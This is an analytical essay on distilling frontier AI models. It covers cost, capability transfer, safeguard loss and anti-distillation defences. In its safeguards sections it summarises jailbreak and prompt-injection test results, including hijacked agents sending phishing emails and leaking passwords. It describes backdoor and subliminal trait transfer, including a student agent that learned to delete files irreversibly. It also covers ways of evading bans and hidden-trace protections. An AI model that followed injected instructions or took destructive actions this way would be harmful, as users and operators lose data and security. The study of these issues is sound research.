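By comparison, training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million. Post-training took nine of the 56 days, or about $440,000 at the same rate. Buying an R1-sized set of answers would cost about 3% as much as training the whole model. Buying the 100 billion tokens would cost nearly three-quarters as much as the whole model and more than four times as much as its post-training. Training on the answers is also cheap. Olmo's four trial SFT runs used about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000.

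These sums leave out the cost of the prompts, resellers' fees and rejected answers. A distiller who keeps one answer in four would pay about $320,000 for the R1-sized set. But the NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The number of tokens per exchange affects the cost even more. If MiniMax's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, its data would have cost $200,000 instead of $2 million.

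According to Help Net Security, the agencies complain that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure omits the "true cost" of distilled data. At $20 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 280 billion tokens to double its stated cost, while the agencies mention only billions of tokens for all six accused companies together. The purchase itself was probably a small expense. The complaint makes more sense if the "true cost" includes the research that went into the teacher model, which a distiller doesn't pay for.

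That research is very expensive. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, cite Epoch data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on compute for research and development since 2024. A distiller who spends $2 million gets only part of the value of that research, because the student learns some of what the teacher can do and none of the methods behind it. But even a small part could be a bargain at that price. Money isn't the main obstacle to distillation for a well-funded developer.

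### Why the effect may be large

Anthropic says that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. The American agencies agree that it significantly shortens development, and describe it as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. On this view, the time saved matters most. A developer entering a new field has no tested prompts or examples of good work, and its model nearly always fails. A strong teacher model can supply hundreds of successful attempts within days, which the developer can then build on with its own training.

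Even Lambert, the best-known sceptic, accepts part of this. He writes in his Interconnects essay that a laboratory without a full training pipeline for a skill can get "massive performance boosts" by quickly distilling a leading model. In the AppWorld results, for example, 270 recordings raised a small model's success rate from 7% to 48%.

Wildeford and Bearman add that the benefits could compound. AI companies increasingly use coding agents to build their next models, by generating training data, writing software and running evaluations. A company that distils a better coding agent would therefore have a better tool for building its later models. This argument is weakened by the fact that a company with enough access to distil Claude can also use Claude as a programmer, and Anthropic says that several of the accused companies did. Distillation adds an agent that the company keeps if it loses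 access to Claude, and can run in as many copies as its chips allow. Wildeford and Bearman also concede that the amount of capability transferred is "unclear and disputed", and that Chinese companies make real advances of their own.

According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson goes further, arguing that distillation now takes place during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important to performance. If he is right, a closed teacher model would contribute to the training stage that sceptics regard as the developer's own work.

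Lambert replies that Chinese laboratories are not using the strongest models, such as Anthropic's Fable, as teachers during reinforcement learning. He says that model graders are unreliable, that Fable would be too expensive, and that DeepSeek's alleged grading requests were too few to have a substantial effect.

Expense is a weaker objection than it sounds. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. Having a closed model read 10,000 tokens of each, at $4 per million tokens (a fifth of the price assumed above for written answers), would have cost about $212,000. DeepSeek spent about $202,000 on the whole training run, so grading every attempt would have roughly doubled the cost, which a large company could afford. Reliability and the difficulty of sending millions of requests through accounts that the provider keeps closing are better objections. The method can work on a small scale.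 In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, advice from a teacher during training added 5.6 points to what reinforcement learning achieved alone. But the students were small and their teacher was an open-weight DeepSeek model, so the result doesn't confirm Thompson's claim about leading companies.

### Why the effect may be modest

Lambert's main argument is that bought answers account for a shrinking part of a model's final performance as companies expand reinforcement learning. Developers use these answers mostly in mid-training or supervised fine-tuning, to give the model its first examples of a behaviour. They then have to generate and filter more data, prepare environments and run a great deal of reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

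The published results for Olmo 3, which Lambert helped to build, support him only partly.

| Test | After SFT | Olmo 3.1, after all training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2% | 78.1% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0% | 68.1% |

Olmo 3 had most of its final ability in mathematics, programming and science before preference tuning and reinforcement learning began. These later stages made a dramatic difference only in following precise instructions. Olmo 3 dates from 2025 and its developers had limited compute, so the balance has probably shifted since then, but an early stage can still contribute a lot.

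A developer can also replace much of what the teacher provides. R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher's examples. If a model succeeds only occasionally, a developer can train it on its own successful attempts before starting reinforcement learning. This takes more compute than buying good examples but reaches the same starting point. A developer who lost access to the teacher would then need more time and chips, but could still train the skill.

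After visiting most of China's leading laboratories, Kevin Xu made a similar argument about data in his newsletter Interconnected, which is separate from Lambert's Interconnects. American developers buy worked examples from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay engineers, consultants and other professionals to produce them. China has no comparable industry, so independent laboratories there distil American models instead. Xu expects Chinese suppliers would appear if there were enough demand, because the business is easy to enter. He thinks ending distillation would be a "temporary setback" for some laboratories.

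Xu thought that laboratories inside large technology companies depended less on distillation because they had data from their own products. He put Alibaba and Xiaomi in this group and said Anthropic had not caught them. Anthropic has since accused both, and attributes by far the most traffic to Alibaba. A company that distills heavily might still manage without it, but having other data evidently isn't enough to make it stop. A Chinese research team also told Xu's group that it had tried local data suppliers and found their work poor, so replacing distilled data might take a while.

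Lambert also argues that the best teacher is often not the strongest model. The developers of Olmo and of OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning examples, found it very hard to improve their methods by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model worked best. In *CoT-Proxy*, however, students of the stronger teacher did much better. The results may differ because of what the students copied. Long reasoning written by one model can be hard for another to imitate, but Kopiczko and colleagues left the student's reasoning alone and taught it mainly which actions to take. Their results are also evidence against Lambert's claim that a teacher's answers are very hard to train on without its full reasoning, at least for students that already reason well.

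The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Lambert accepts that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, and Wildeford and Bearman accept that distillation doesn't account for everything Chinese companies have achieved. They differ mainly over how long a developer would need to reach the same ability without the teacher model. A delay of several months could matter little to AI development in China but a great deal to an American company whose lead is not much longer.

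### When the student beats the teacher

The White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Xu also thinks a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. If these claims were right, distillation could help a developer follow the leaders but never overtake them.

*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) offers a counterexample from cybersecurity. Lebovic's team tested models on ten scenarios that required finding and exploiting real weaknesses, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The team had discovered the weaknesses itself and not published them, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both outperformed Claude Opus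 4.6, the model they were allegedly distilled from. Even a small Qwen 3.6 model that can run on a laptop in compressed form regularly beat Opus in some scenarios.

This is better evidence of practical ability than a public benchmark. In Lebovic's earlier tests, the large Qwen 3.5 model did very badly on his scenarios despite having scored well on public benchmarks. But ten scenarios in one field are a small sample. Lebovic also cautions that the small Qwen is not a general substitute for Opus, and reports that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both outperformed GLM 5.1.

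The result refutes the idea that a student model can't surpass its teacher, but it doesn't show how much of the students' capability came from the teacher. Lebovic assumes the alleged distillation happened. If it did, whatever put the students ahead of Opus must have come from elsewhere, such as other teachers, better data or reinforcement learning. The case therefore supports the sceptics' emphasis on the developer's own work at least as much as it supports the accusation of copying. Lambert gives a similar example from Anthropic, where a smaller Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. He thinks this was partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

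A student can outperform its teacher because training doesn't have to reproduce the teacher's average answer. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time and a checker removes the incorrect solutions. The student trains only on correct solutions, and may learn to solve such problems more reliably than the teacher did. Reinforcement learning can improve the student further, because the reward depends on solving the problem, not on resembling the teacher.

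### The missing comparison

Nobody has published an experiment that trains the same capable model with and without a closed teacher's data, then puts both versions through the rest of post-training. Such an experiment would settle most of this question. Allouah and colleagues ran a small test comparing closed models' reasoning with bare answers as training data, but their student was weak and they stopped after supervised fine-tuning. Kopiczko and colleagues used a better student and compared a closed teacher with an open-weight one, but they tested narrow skills and did no reinforcement learning afterwards.

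A proper comparison would train several copies of one strong base model on the same prompts. One copy would learn from a leading closed model's answers, another from the best open-weight model's answers, and another from its own attempts that passed a checker. A further copy could learn from solutions written by paid experts. Every copy would then go through the same reinforcement learning. Including the open-weight teacher is essential because a developer who loses access to Claude or GPT still has other models to learn from.

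The researchers would test the copies at several points during that last stage. If the copy without a closed teacher needed three times as much computing to catch up, the closed teacher would have cut the computing for that stage by two-thirds. If it never caught up, the teacher would have supplied something that further training could not. The tests would need unpublished tasks, some in the fields covered by the prompts and others far outside them, to distinguish a narrow skill from a general improvement.

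The accused companies could run this experiment on their own models but have little reason to publish the results. Most outside researchers would have to break a provider's terms to run it. The American providers face neither problem, since they own the closed teachers and can download a strong open-weight base model as the student. At Olmo 3's rates, post-training four copies would cost about $1.8 million, plus the cost of the data. Anthropic or OpenAI could test their central claim about distillation for less than the hypothetical price of MiniMax's data.

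## What happens to safeguards and hidden traits

Anthropic and OpenAI warn that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Providers train their closed models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also run separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous prompts and answers. The classifiers stay on the provider's servers, so a distiller never gets them. Whether the distilled model refuses anything depends on its own training.

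A distiller's training data usually contains few refusals. A developer who wants a student model that programs well sends the teacher programming tasks, most of which it has no reason to refuse. The usual filters remove any refusals that do occur, because a refusal isn't a working program. The student is then never trained on examples of the teacher refusing dangerous requests. The developer could collect such examples or write its own safety training, so the student's safeguards depend largely on how much its developer cares about them.

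This happens even when one company owns both models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek trained R1 for safety with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek documented no such training for the smaller models it distilled from R1. OpenAI, by contrast, trained its small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering.

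### Whether distillation weakens refusals

Many distillers start from a model that already works as an assistant, so the student may already have refusals that distillation can weaken. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports a systematic loss of safety in the models distilled from R1, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that students from several model families became more useful after distillation on harmless tasks but also complied more often with harmful requests.

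The second result comes closer than the first to showing that distillation causes the loss, because it concerns refusals the students already had. But it doesn't show that the teacher is the cause. Earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmless examples written by people can also erode refusals. The damage may come from any further training that leaves out safety examples. If so, a developer who replaced the closed teacher with human experts would have the same problem.

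Adding the teacher's refusals to the training data doesn't reliably preserve safeguards in the student. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to protect models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, by training them on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini. The students became less safe. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, and the paper suggests that distillation magnified this small weakness. The damage that fine-tuning ordinarily does to safeguards could explain the result equally well.

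Other attempts have gone better. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a model distilled from R1 became 25.3% safer after training on safety data from a Qwen3 model, but its reasoning got worse. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), students trained specifically on a teacher's safety reasoning still fell short of their teachers, partly because they sometimes reverted to the habits of their base models.

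Developers can also overdo safety training. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Both refused more harmful requests than the original, but they also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless ones, compared with 1.6% before the safety training. A company competing for customers has a reason to avoid refusing so many harmless requests.

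Apart from refusals, some of a model's behaviours can get worse while others improve. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared a model distilled from a reasoning teacher with an ordinary assistant model. The distilled model produced stereotypes about twice as often on ordinary prompts (10.5% against 4.9%), but it leaked private information less often in one test designed to extract it (49.7% against 96.5%).

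### Tests of the accused companies' models

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested several models from companies accused of unauthorised distillation. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords.

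These are large differences, but besides their use of distillation, DeepSeek and the American companies also differ in their base models, safety training and commercial incentives. DeepSeek also denies that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning, so it is disputed whether R1 was a distilled model in the relevant sense.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found more mixed results for a newer model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a public jailbreak. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It refused none of the ten longer tasks in which testers asked it to develop working attacks on software.

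The comparison with American models isn't quite fair to GLM-5.2's training. CAISI tested the American models with their providers' classifiers switched on and the Chinese models without any, because people who run open-weight models themselves would normally run them without classifiers. This is a sensible way to compare what the public can get, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models' own refusals.

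Safeguards evidently vary a great deal among companies accused of distillation, and the available scores don't suggest that distillation is the main cause of weak ones. In July 2026, the security company F5 scored models on resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 led with 93, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 got 81, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 got 47. Yet Anthropic attributes far more distillation traffic to Alibaba than to Zhipu, and says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen3.5. F5 has products to sell, and its scores are only one measure. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably more robust than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

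The models' political behaviour also suggests that the developer matters more than the teacher. In a 2025 test, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% when asked in English. This behaviour is unlikely to have come from Claude or GPT. Moonshot may have trained it in deliberately, or the model may have picked it up from Chinese text during pretraining.

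A developer can add refusals that work only against straightforward requests. According to *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but almost always complied under adversarial testing. In July 2025, the Chinese government institute CAICT rated nine of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as medium risk in its own tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results, so outsiders can't use them to compare companies.

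### Traits that pass unintentionally

A student model can also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody meant to transfer. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as a favourite animal, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, although the numbers had no apparent connection with animals. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found that it happened mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model.

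A little algebra shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the student has weights *θ* and the teacher has weights *θ* + *d*, where *d* is the small change that gave the teacher its preference. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, for a particular prompt. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step changes the student's weights by:

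Δ*θ* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

Here *η* is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved towards the teacher, take the dot product of this change with *d*:

*d* · Δ*θ* = *η* ‖*Jd*‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards a teacher that likes owls. If the two models have different designs, *d* isn't a possible change to the student's weights, so the argument fails. The argument also doesn't show how far the student moves, or whether that is far enough to acquire the preference.

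*Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that the effect doesn't occur reliably for every preference, model or training method. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found it in a model with only 160 million weights, but its strength varied widely with the settings used to train the teacher. Training the student for longer could strengthen the preference but made the student worse at predicting text. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that process images as well as text, where it grew as the student trained on more of the teacher's data.

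A Chinese company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers has less reason to worry about subliminal learning, because its model and Claude don't share a starting point. The risk is greater if the company later uses the distilled model to teach other versions built on the same base.

### Unsafe habits in agents

An April 2026 experiment found a similar effect with a dangerous habit instead of a harmless preference for an animal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts. They then had it write 400 short plans for 60 tasks that gave no reason to delete anything, such as recording test results. They discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe" and trained a student model on the rest.

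The team tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a milder action like archiving it. They trained each student three times with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training.

| Teacher and student | Chose deletion before training | After training (average) | Individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
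| Llama, 8 billion weights, for both | 1.2% | 35.5% | 8.8%, 37.8%, 59.8% |
| Qwen, 14 billion weights, for both | 3.8% | 33.1% | all above 3.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights, for both | 6.6% | 22.8% | all above 6.6% |
| Llama (8 billion) teaching Qwen (7 billion) | 16.2% | 25.5% | 3.6%, 35.4%, 37.4% |

The runs differ so much that the averages are only rough guides. When the team removed a single plan from one student's training data, that student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. The Llama-to-Qwen result is the most relevant to API distillation because the two models come from different companies, but one of its three runs ended lower than it started.

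Part of the effect came from the teacher's short plans rather than its training to delete. Its plans ran to about ten words and usually contained one action, while an untrained model's ran to about 65 words and contained three or four. A student that copies the short style commits to one action immediately, and sometimes that action is destructive. To measure this, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher in the same style but with reversible actions in place of deletion. Its student chose deletion 6.9% of the time.

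They then let the agents act over several turns and investigate first without penalty. The deleting teacher's student began with a destructive action in 24.9% of episodes, compared with 4.9% for the reversible teacher's student. It irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the other student and 6.4% for the untrained model.

Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what transmitted the habit. A second model checked 1,200 filtered plans and found only one to remove. The filter itself may have transmitted the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the Llama teacher's plans, so the remaining tasks may have formed a pattern even though each plan seemed to show no sign of the habit. But at the larger sizes, the filter kept most of the plans and the habit was still transmitted.

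The students mostly obeyed when a prompt explicitly forbade deletion, and a more realistic test of shell commands produced too few cases to show anything. The team had also deliberately given the teacher an extreme habit that a commercial model is unlikely to have. The experiment is more useful as a warning that a distiller who inspects every answer for unsafe content can still end up with an unsafe student, and will find out only by testing how the student behaves.

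### What passes through text

Some hidden traits need more than text to pass from teacher to student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, October 2026) compared two of them in small Qwen and Gemma models. Some teachers had trained on material from a benchmark, and others had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a secret trigger. The students trained either on the teachers' text or on their logits, using number sequences or answers to general questions.

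Benchmark knowledge passed from teachers to students through text. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary answers gained an average of 4.8 points on GPQA, and those trained only on number sequences gained 3.2. These gains are less impressive than they look. The students started at 24% to 29%, about what guessing would give on GPQA's four-option questions, and in a check on the smallest student, number sequences from a teacher without the benchmark training produced more than half of the gain.

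ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, gives better evidence. The smallest student's score rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after it trained on number sequences from the benchmark-trained teacher, but fell to 47.4% when it trained instead on sequences from the ordinary teacher. A company could therefore inflate its benchmark scores by distilling from a teacher that had seen the questions, even if its own data contained none of them.

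The backdoors hardly passed through text. The teachers refused nearly every triggered request, but students trained on their text refused 1.72%, slightly less than the 2.19% for untrained models. Students trained on logits refused 20.47% on average and 85.5% at most. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of these tests only once, but the difference is large and appears in both model families.

They attribute this to the backdoor being conditional. If no prompt contains the trigger, the teacher's text never shows the behaviour, but its logits may still reveal a slight tendency towards it. The same reasoning applies to ordinary refusals, which also appear only in response to certain prompts. A distiller who buys text about mathematics and programming would probably pick up neither.

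A teacher's outputs may also contain some of its own training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that models readily repeat examples from their post-training, sometimes almost word for word. A student would then be trained partly on the teacher's original data, including material the teacher's developer had paid for and kept secret. They studied only open models, so it isn't clear how much of this happens through a closed API.

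### Dangerous skill from permitted answers

A teacher model that refuses dangerous requests can still pass on dangerous skills, because harmless and harmful work often depend on the same abilities. For example, repairing a flaw in a program and exploiting it both require finding it first. Refusals keep the most explicit examples out of the distiller's data, but much of the general knowledge behind those examples remains. In January 2026, researchers reported that fine-tuning on a safeguarded model's permitted outputs had recovered part of a hazardous capability.

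Refusals still make distillation harder. When Zhipu allegedly failed to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, it turned to models that its employees thought had weaker safeguards. It would have had little reason to switch if the answers Fable's safeguards allowed had been just as useful.

A student model with only part of its teacher's skill may still be more useful to a criminal, who can't easily get the teacher to help. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the American agencies say learned from Claude. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had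 no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, while the American models were tested with their providers' external safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't arrange.

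## Defences against distillation and what they cost

A provider that sells access to a model can screen its customers, watch their traffic or change what the model returns. All these defences burden honest customers to some degree, because a provider can rarely be sure which customers are distilling.

### Accounts and identity

The simplest defence is to check who is opening an account. According to Help Net Security, the September 2026 advisory recommends stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions that send as many requests as a large company would. Such checks stop a distiller who signs up hundreds of times under invented names. They do much less against one who uses what the agencies call a "transfer station", a grey-market proxy that resells access and hides where requests come from, because the accounts behind the proxy may have passed every check.

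Limits on each account's use have a similar weakness. At the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, accounts averaged about 850 requests a day. With a limit of 100 a day, the operators would have needed about 30,000 accounts instead of about 3,500 to send as many requests. That would have been harder and more expensive, but Anthropic had already accused the same company of using almost 25,000. The limit would also stop an honest programmer whose coding agent makes several hundred requests in an afternoon.

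### Coordinated traffic

Providers can also look for accounts that behave alike. The agencies suggest watching for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and sudden changes in identifying details. Each sign has innocent explanations. Many companies, for example, run automated jobs overnight. The evidence is stronger when hundreds of accounts show the same signs together.

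Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, consider this kind of detection more promising than any change to single answers. But they think existing systems probably recognise campaigns only after the distiller has the data. Detecting a campaign as it happens is harder because the provider first has to work out which accounts belong together.

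A ban may also achieve little if the distiller has other means of access. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies' software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. This is the main argument for sharing information between companies. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* lists such sharing among the advisory's three immediate steps, and says it should include cloud platforms and resellers as well as AI developers. If one company passes on a banned group's payment details and network addresses, the others can refuse that group too. However, this means that rival companies exchange data about their customers, and one company's mistake could lock an honest customer out of all their services.

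### Hidden scores and hidden reasoning

Withholding logits makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it, and honest developers lose a convenient way to measure how confident the model is in an answer.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes two practices, hiding the reasoning trace and reducing it to a summary. Both make the model less useful to customers, who can no longer check how it reached its answer. Javaheri and colleagues say summaries can also keep a model from revealing passwords and access keys it has memorised.

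Summaries of a model's reasoning are a weaker defence against distillation than they first appear. Javaheri and colleagues collected summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and reconstructed approximate reasoning from them. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on the reconstructions, then applied reinforcement learning. For Claude and GPT, they also trained students on the real hidden traces, which they obtained through a flaw they reported to the companies. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on reconstructions did about as well as those trained on the real traces.

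In a parallel test with an open-weight teacher, the reconstructions looked worse right after distillation, and the gap closed only during reinforcement learning. A provider that tests its defence on a freshly distilled student would therefore overestimate the protection. The experiments covered only mathematics and small students and left out the providers' strongest models.

Even answers without a reasoning summary contain material useful for distillation. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on responses from GPT-5.6 Luna, with and without reconstructed reasoning.

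| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 27.22% | 15.00% |
| Luna's visible answers | 42.82% | 23.40% |
| Luna's visible answers with reconstructed reasoning | 51.75% | 29.80% |

The visible answers alone added 15.6 points on GSM8K and 8.4 on MATH-500, and the reconstructed traces added a further 8.93 and 6.40. More than half of the total gain on both benchmarks therefore came from text that Luna's customers can read. These results are from single runs with a weak student model.

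It is also unclear how much of the extra gain came from Luna. The model that reconstructed the reasoning had learned from the traces of four open-weight model families and could already reason well. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether that model's own solutions, written without seeing Luna's answers, would have taught the student just as much. If they would have, the experiment is better evidence of how easily a distiller can replace a closed model's traces than of what leaks from the answers.

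### Antidistillation sampling

Other defences change the model's output so that it still serves the customer but makes poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known method. At each step, the teacher model favours tokens to which it assigns high probability and that would also worsen the performance of a student model trained on them.

The provider doesn't know what model the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. Let *θ* be the stand-in's weights and *L*(*θ*) its loss on a task the provider wants to protect, such as mathematics. Training the stand-in on answer *y* to prompt *x* shifts its weights in the direction that makes *y* more likely, which is ∇ ln *p*ₛ(*y* | *x*). For a small step, the loss on the protected task falls in proportion to:

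*v*(*x*, *y*) = −∇*L*(*θ*) · ∇ ln *p*ₛ(*y* | *x*)

This number measures how useful the answer is to a distiller. It is positive if training on the answer helps the student and negative if it does harm. If *p*ₜ is the teacher's ordinary probability for an answer, the defended teacher uses:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) × exp(−*λ* *v*(*x*, *y*))

The setting *λ* controls the strength of the defence, and at zero the teacher is unchanged. In practice the software applies the rule to one token at a time and estimates *v* instead of calculating it exactly.

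Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their values to a distiller are +1, 0 and −1. With *λ* at 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.54, 0.25 and 0.21. With *λ* at 1, they become about 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, so the token that was originally least likely is now the most likely. A strong defence damages the product because the tokens that teach a student most are often the ones that make the answer good.

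### Students that adapt

Early tests of such defences assumed that the distiller would train on every answer equally. Allouah and colleagues dropped this assumption in May 2026 by modelling teacher and student as players in a game. The teacher moves first and alters its answers within a fixed limit, so that they stay useful to customers. The student sees the result and decides how much weight to give each answer in training. The teacher is looking for:

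min (over its own alterations) max (over the student's weightings) of the average *v*(*x*, *y*)

KL divergence limits both how far the altered teacher may move from the original and how far the student's weighting may move from treating all answers equally. If *v* is fixed, the teacher's best move is to multiply the probability of an answer by exp(−*λv*), which is the rule behind antidistillation sampling. The student's best move is to multiply the answer's weight in training by exp(*ηv*), where *η* controls how selective the student is. In effect, the student gives more weight to answers that the defence failed to spoil. It would give little weight to one defended trace that began with a problem about a spaceship and then repeated the word "raiding" over and over.

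The same analysis led Allouah and colleagues to a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts. It treats an answer as valuable to a distiller if the teacher considers it much more likely than the stand-in does, which requires no gradients. The defended teacher's probabilities are then a blend of the two models':

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*)^(1 − *γ*) × *p*ₛ(*y* | *x*)^*γ*

The provider is deliberately making its model more like a weaker one. If the stand-in gives the three tokens in the example probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and *γ* is 0.65, the teacher's probabilities change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.51, 0.27 and 0.21.

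The team tested both defences on a teacher with 7 billion weights and a Llama student with 3 billion.

| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student trained on all answers equally | Student that adapts | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
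| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's accuracy by 23 points, but it lowered the accuracy of a student that adapted by reweighting the answers by only about five. It also made the answers honest customers received about five points less accurate, and the provider needed nearly three times as long to generate each one. The trade-off was better on MATH, where customers lost less than a point of accuracy, but the student there had learned so little that there wasn't much to protect. A real distiller could also do more than reweight the answers, such as choosing new prompts or rewriting the answers.

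Customers can lose readable reasoning as well as accuracy. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a defence must also keep the reasoning fluent and usable. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade how easily a reader could check each trace, and traces from Product-of-Experts received more high scores than those from antidistillation sampling. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to limit the damage by altering only a few influential parts of each trace, which should also make the changes harder for a distiller to notice.

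Reinforcement learning can undo the damage to the student as well. Javaheri and colleagues used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. They distilled the answers into a Qwen model with half a billion weights, then trained it with reinforcement learning. At the two lower strengths, the student almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers, and it did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the highest strength did the student lasting harm, and it left the teacher too inaccurate to sell. The models were tiny, but a company that can afford a large distillation campaign can presumably also afford reinforcement learning.

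### Rewriting the traces

A provider can instead let the model answer normally and have a second model rewrite its reasoning before the customer sees it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, used a language model to search for the rewriting instructions that would do the most harm to student models. The final answer had to remain correct and the reasoning coherent.

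The reported results are much better than those of antidistillation sampling. Rewriting cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3% and left it below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. But the rewriter was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 17 times as many weights as the teacher, and it corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. The provider of a leading model does not have a far stronger model to do the rewriting, and would have to pay for a second model to process every answer.

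Accuracy is also a poor measure of this defence's drawbacks, because it counts only final answers while the defence changes the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues found that the method could seriously reduce the quality of the reasoning traces.

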